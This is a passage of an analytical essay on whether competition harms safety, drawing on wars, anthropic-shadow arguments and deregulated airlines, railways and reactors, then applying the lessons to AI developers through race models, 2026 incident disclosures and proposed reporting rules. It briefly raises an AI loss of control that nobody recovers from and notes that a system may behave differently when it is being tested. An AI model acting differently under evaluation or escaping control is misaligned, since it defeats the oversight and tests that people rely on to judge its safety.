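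Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed. He kept the dates of the 95 wars and drew each one's size at random from the historical record. Sixty-two percent of these histories included a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, so a long peace would often occur by luck even without a change in risk.

That test counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the record. A stricter critic might fix the break at 1940. Five or fewer of the 24 large wars would then fall after it by chance about 10% of the time, which is still not significant. The choice of 1940 also favors finding a decline, because people pick that date knowing what followed.

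Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. If large wars keep breaking out once every 12.8 years, the difference will take about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. The peace that began in 1945 would have to last until around 2100 before we could infer from the count of wars alone that the risk had fallen.

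*Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), a review of research on prediction, cites a stronger claim by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically because the gaps between wars are so long. Clauset's reading is more useful. He says that the record can't rule out a change but does put an upper limit on its size. If the rate of large wars had fallen tenfold after 1939, the chance of five or more by 2003 would have been less than 1%.

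Clauset also warns that a steady total can hide changes that offset each other. Europe became more peaceful after 1945, while wars in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia became more common. Similarly, an industry's accident rate could stay steady while established firms became safer and new ones became more dangerous.

### Disasters that leave no one to record them

Records can also leave out the worst disasters because no one survives to write them down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

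"Anthropic Shadow" gives an example in which a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and only one in 11 of these would have an eruption in its past. If the survivors took one in 11 as the risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the disaster, no surviving planet would have one in its past, however high the risk.

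Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that the argument ignores the evidence from survival. Survival suggests that the risk is low, because dangerous planets seldom last long enough for anyone to study their history. He argues that this effect cancels the one the argument describes, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk.

The cancellation is easy to check with numbers. Suppose people on a planet have survived 11 periods and find one eruption in their past. They want to compare a dangerous world, with a risk of one in two per period, with a safer one, where the risk is one in 11.

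- Given that they survived, one eruption in 11 periods is 3.9 times as likely in the dangerous world. This is the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Surviving all 11 periods is 281 times as likely in the safer world.
- Together, the evidence favours the safer world by 281 / 3.9, or 72 to 1.

Getting heads once in 11 coin flips gives exactly the same odds, 72 to 1, in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin. The survivors could have ignored their own survival and just counted eruptions.

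*Against anthropic shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the point with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who pulls the trigger and survives would be foolish to swap guns for the second round. At the outset, a player who plans to keep the first gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to swap has about a one in 1,000 chance. Survival is therefore evidence about the gun, even though the player could not have observed their own death.

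The dispute isn't quite over. Thomas acknowledges that his conclusion depends on a contested philosophical question, whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. According to the forum post, the bias can return if there are many inhabited planets and we think of ourselves as a random pick from the observers alive at one particular stage of their planet's history, but that choice is arbitrary. I find no equally simple reply to the roulette example, and the objection seems stronger.

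Whether the argument is right hardly matters for industrial accidents, because plane crashes and meltdowns leave plenty of people to record them. Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural hazards and say that deep history generally reveals little about man-made ones. For a new technology that could cause a disaster with no survivors, the short record is the bigger problem. Ten years without such a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 26% a year.

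A milder kind of selection does affect studies of firms. A researcher who looks back at the records of airlines flying today will miss those that closed after a crash. Thomas gives a similar example, in which a researcher finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This would be informative only if the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young. Likewise, a study of airlines should start with every airline that was flying at the beginning of the period.

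### The case for taking null results seriously

Null results are still informative, but how much one should change a reader's mind depends on the study's power. If a reader thinks competition is equally likely to raise accidents by 50% or to have no effect, a null result from a study with 80% power should lower the probability they assign to this harm from 50% to 17%. If the study had only 11% power, as with five expected accidents in each group, that probability should fall only to 48%.

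Tests based on frequent accidents often have good statistical power. Large US airlines have enough accidents that a doubling of the rate would show within about a year, and no such jump followed deregulation in 1978. Many critics expected deregulation to cause harm through poor maintenance, tired crews and inexperienced pilots. These should cause small accidents as well as large ones, so the lack of a jump is evidence against the strongest versions of their argument, even for catastrophic accidents.

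Weak null results can also add up. Suppose three studies each have 40% power and all find nothing. If their errors are independent, a reader who initially gave the effect a 50% chance of being real should lower that to about 20%. If all three share the same flaw, they provide little more evidence than one study, which would lower it only to 39%.

The studies of airlines, reactors and railways have partly different flaws. The airline results depend on an assumed trend in technology, and a natural slowdown in aircraft technology would make competition look more dangerous than it is. The reactor comparison doesn't depend on such a trend, but some of the sold plants were recovering from unusually bad years, which makes competition look safer than it is. British railways gained automatic braking soon after privatisation, which biases the results in the same direction. All three industries also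 kept strict safety regulators, so even together the results can't support a conclusion about markets without one.

The evidence on catastrophes is also too weak to show that competition causes them. Critics can fairly say that a null result on ordinary accidents may not carry over to catastrophes, but the record supports them no more than it supports their opponents, and competition could just as well make catastrophes rarer. The closest critics have to direct evidence is the three fatal crashes on new airlines, which concern newcomers rather than competition as a whole.

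A critic who believes that the worst accidents have become more likely should say what else would have changed if that were true, such as the results of backup-equipment tests or emergency drills. Researchers can compare those results between sold and kept reactors without waiting for a meltdown.

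## What carries over to advanced AI

Anyone predicting how competition will affect the safety of AI has to borrow evidence from other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in the same position around 2000, when utilities had only just begun to sell their reactors. It hired a team led by Vicki Bier, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to study industries that had opened to competition earlier. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier, Joosten and colleagues, 2001) examined US airlines, US railroads and British nuclear power.

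### An earlier transfer between industries

*Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that the team drew on more than 250 documents and on interviews with managers, union representatives and safety regulators. The team ran no statistical analysis of its own, and it was asked to look for ways deregulation could do harm.

Even so, they found that airlines and railroads had better safety records after deregulation than before. Railroads halved their workforce but spent nearly five times as much a year on track, and derailments and collisions fell sharply. British reactor managers paid closer attention to equipment and the rules because they wanted to avoid costly shutdowns.

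Safety held up best where it also helped output. The problems came mostly from rapid reorganisation. Union Pacific had serious safety problems after taking over a rival railroad, Southern Pacific. British nuclear companies sometimes laid people off before their work had gone away, and came to rely heavily on contractors. British inspectors responded by requiring companies to analyse the safety effects of major staffing changes before making them.

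Bier and colleagues concluded that deregulation "need not be incompatible with a reasonable safety record", but they added caveats. All three industries had kept their safety regulators, and each had an advantage that US reactors might lack. Aircraft technology was improving anyway, railroads became more profitable because they could close lines that lost money, and British reactors received large subsidies. The team therefore did not credit deregulation with the improvements, and warned that US reactors might do worse. They also noted that the NRC had cut its staff from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000, whereas the British inspectorate had hired more people before privatisation.

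Bier told Meiller that the speed of change was itself a danger, and that weak finances were clearly linked to poor safety, though the cause of the link was unclear. The later studies of US reactors fit her team's conclusion, at least for ordinary safety events.

The team listed the conditions that had protected safety in the earlier industries and asked whether the new industry shared them. This is a good method for AI.

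### Five assumptions about AI developers

Applying results from airlines or reactors to AI developers requires assuming that a safety regulator already oversees the developers, the technology is fairly stable, there are many independent units to compare, firms bear the losses they cause, and people survive the accidents and learn from them.

The assumption about regulators is weak. The newest US federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop their models or require them to publish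 audit results.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies with such models must also report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

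US companies can also face negligence suits. Kierans and colleagues argue that this gives even voluntary standards some legal force, because courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just what was common. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio, though most owners didn't. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and none of these laws creates the kind of strict regulator that Hausman's result for reactors depends on.

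AI is also changing much faster than airline technology did. Rose's uncertainty about the airline trend left the predicted accident rate after 18 years uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. If the danger from each use of an AI system could be either halving or doubling every year, the predicted rate after two years could be anywhere from a quarter of its starting level to four times that level. Competition would need a very large effect to be detectable against a range that wide. Many critics of the AI race also fear that competition speeds up progress, so adjusting for each model's capability would remove much of the effect they worry about.

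Advanced AI has few developers to compare, and they aren't independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers, build on the same published methods, and may use the same outside testers. Each builds its own system, so the industry-wide risk can grow with the number of developers.

AI firms bear only part of the losses from accidents. A reactor shutdown costs its operator money immediately, but a hidden flaw in a model costs its developer nothing until the flaw shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that falling behind competitors is probably a more pressing threat to many AI firms' survival than liability for a rare disaster.

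Most AI accidents will be survivable, and developers can learn from them as airlines do. Developers also share an interest in avoiding a notorious accident. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected them to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash. But developers could not learn from the accident that worries people most, a loss of control that nobody recovers from. Even ignoring observer selection, a few years without such a disaster put only a very loose upper limit on its yearly risk.

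Results about visible, costly failures are the most likely to carry over to advanced AI, and the already weak results about disasters are the least likely. People who argue about AI market structure therefore rely mostly on theory.

### The case for coordination or fewer developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe safety as a collective action problem. A company that takes time to test carefully may lose the advantage of being first. Every company might prefer that all were careful, yet each has a reason to hurry. Customers do little to correct this because they can't judge how safe a complex system is. The three propose cooperation, which they think is more likely when companies trust each other and gain little by not cooperating.

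They acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers, in which case the pressure to hurry is weaker. They also note that a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the race into a formula. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

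s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Cutting corners only hurts a team that would have won anyway, and with more teams, each is less likely to be that team.

But adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams play safe and weak ones gamble. If capability matters enough, the chance of disaster is

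(en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1) × μ^n)

With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the model gives 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 1, where skimping on safety matters much more, it gives 56% for two teams and 72% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

Gan models AI labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each lab gains from arriving first but counts only its own part of the danger its speed adds. He gives these results for the chance of a catastrophe:

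| Case | Months to develop the most advanced system | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

If only one of three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, it would achieve only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. Gan also finds that making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the racing risk only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

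The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest strength that produces that share. The model therefore can't show that labs are racing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength produces the assumed share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%, but he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than general estimates.

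Two rivals may also restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can pause or speed up at any time, while safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Starting level with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if the hazard is greater than

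(1 − g) × (α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which their profits grow when both race. If racing raises profits by 1% a month and safety research advances at half of full speed, the threshold is 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. At a risk of 4% a year, both firms would rather race, although the public, whose losses they don't count, might strongly object. When the risk is intermediate, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint. When it is high, only restraint is stable.

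These models disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The findings differ because teams in the earlier model choose their level of safety once, while firms in the later one can respond to what they see. Real developers can also respond, so the later finding seems a better guide to whether they should disclose their progress.

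There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind. By contrast, the airlines Madsen studied had the most accidents when they were close to their profit target.

### The case for competition

Advocates of competition argue that rivals give firms a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy access to one AI provider's model and compete for customers. In this setting, accidents raise a company's costs, and safety training reduces them.

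An example with his equations shows why competition increases investment in safety. Suppose two companies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs of 0.4 per unit. If one invests in safety and cuts its costs to 0.3, its profit before paying for the investment rises by 49%, and its rival's falls by 11%. The investing company would pay up to 49% of its old profit for the improvement. If the two companies were maximising their joint profit, they would pay only up to 38% of one company's old profit, because they would count the rival's loss.

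The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy also warns that strict rules could lower profits enough to drive the provider out of the market.

A second argument is about dependence on a few companies. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) calls for more scrutiny of alternatives to a market dominated by a few large general models, and proposes using many specialised ones together. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mostly protect the firms already in the lead. That warning has some historical support, since the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines from new ones for decades.

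Gan's model also provides an argument for openness. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without an agreement. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that their releases also reach foreign rivals.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides studying different harms. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and models errors that drive away a company's customers. For errors of that kind, the evidence from reactors and airlines also suggests that competition does little harm. The race models leave out customers and focus on a disaster that mostly harms people outside the company that causes it. Both could be right, in which case competition would make everyday AI products safer and a catastrophe more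 likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competition can push reasonable firms towards a dangerous result but doesn't always reduce safety, so judging its effects requires evidence from each setting.

Even *Beyond Monoliths* argues that intense competition leads companies to rush products to market. It objects to a few companies racing for a prize that mostly goes to the winner. Such a market is both concentrated and competitive, so neither a count of firms nor the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can describe it. Labs also have an alternative to racing or merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that they could remain rivals while sharing safety research, although Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

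### The 2026 incidents as data

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed safety incidents involving their AI systems, but these incidents provide almost no evidence about how market structure affects safety.

All four companies compete in the same market at the same time, so there is no group under a different market structure to compare them with. Ranking them by how hard they compete wouldn't help much either. The ranking would match the order of their incident counts perfectly by chance one time in 24. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse order, which raises the probability to one in 12, and that is not significant at the usual 5% level.

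Two of the cases also involved the same outside testing contractor. If the contractor's mistakes contributed to both, the cases are closer to one piece of evidence about the contractor than to two about the developers.

Disclosure was voluntary, so the counts partly reflect how many incidents each company found and published, as they do for airlines. Competition could increase or reduce disclosure, since a company may publish to look more open than its rivals or keep quiet to protect sales. One company's announcement may prompt others to search their own records, which would produce a cluster of reports even if the danger had not risen.

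Nobody outside the companies knows the exposure, such as how many hours the systems ran or how many tests they went through. Developers also replace models so often that the systems that caused the incidents may be out of use by the time there are enough incidents to compare.

Each disclosure is still useful on its own, because a single case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. Analysts could also weight each incident by how close it came to disaster, as the NRC does with precursors. No published study seems to have related competition among developers to real AI incidents yet.

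### Data that would help

Mandatory incident reporting would fix part of the problem. Regulators would need to define a serious incident in advance and also require developers to report how much their systems ran, in testing and in public use. If two groups of developers each had 50 serious incidents a year, regulators could detect a doubling of one group's rate in about six months.

More incidents can't make up for having few developers, though. Suppose developers' rates typically differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to competition, such as what their systems do. That is a standard deviation of about 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. With two developers under each of two market structures, the difference between the group averages has the same standard deviation, however many incidents each developer reports. For 80% power, the true effect would have to be 2.8 times that standard deviation,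 or a sevenfold difference in rates. Comparing the same developers before and after the market changes removes the lasting differences between them, so reporting should start before the change.

An independent body could make developers easier to compare by running the same tests under the same conditions on every major model. With 1,000 runs per model, it could usually tell a 5% failure rate from an 8% one. Such tests don't depend on what companies choose to disclose, but they cover only the failures the testers think of, and a system may behave differently when it is being tested.

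When rules take effect at different times in different places, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as with the reactor sales, and compare developers that a new law covers with developers it doesn't. They can also compare models just above and just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, although a company may keep a model below the threshold on purpose. The larger difficulty is that a developer often sells the same model everywhere, so a European rule may also change what Americans use and make the rule look less effective than it is.

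These comparisons would measure the effect of safety regulation. To study market structure, researchers need to observe changes in competition, such as a merger between developers, a developer's exit from the market, or a rival's release of a strong free model. Few such events will happen, so it is important to keep good records of what each developer did before and after them.

It would be useful for developers to log when each model's training ended, when its safety testing began and ended, and when customers got access. Researchers could check whether testing gets shorter after a rival releases a model. If testing typically takes 60 days, with a standard deviation of 20, 16 releases that follow a rival's launch and 16 that don't would be enough to detect a cut of about 20 days. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since airlines in Kennet's study overhauled engines less often without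 having more shutdowns. But the results would show whether companies respond to rivals as the race models assume.

Researchers could test the models more directly with records of spending. If developers reported what share of their computing power went to safety research and what share to capability research, researchers could check Gan's prediction that labs partly cancel extra safety effort by racing faster. Companies will regard these figures as trade secrets, and sharing them with rivals could raise antitrust problems, so a regulator or auditor would have to collect them in confidence. The regulator or auditor would also need a fixed definition of safety research, or companies could improve their figures by relabelling other work.

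Bier's study suggests also keeping a record of staffing cuts. The British nuclear inspectors' rule on staffing changes gave them notice of each major cut before it happened. A similar rule for AI developers would record the date of every large cut to a safety team, and researchers could compare these cuts with later test results and incidents.
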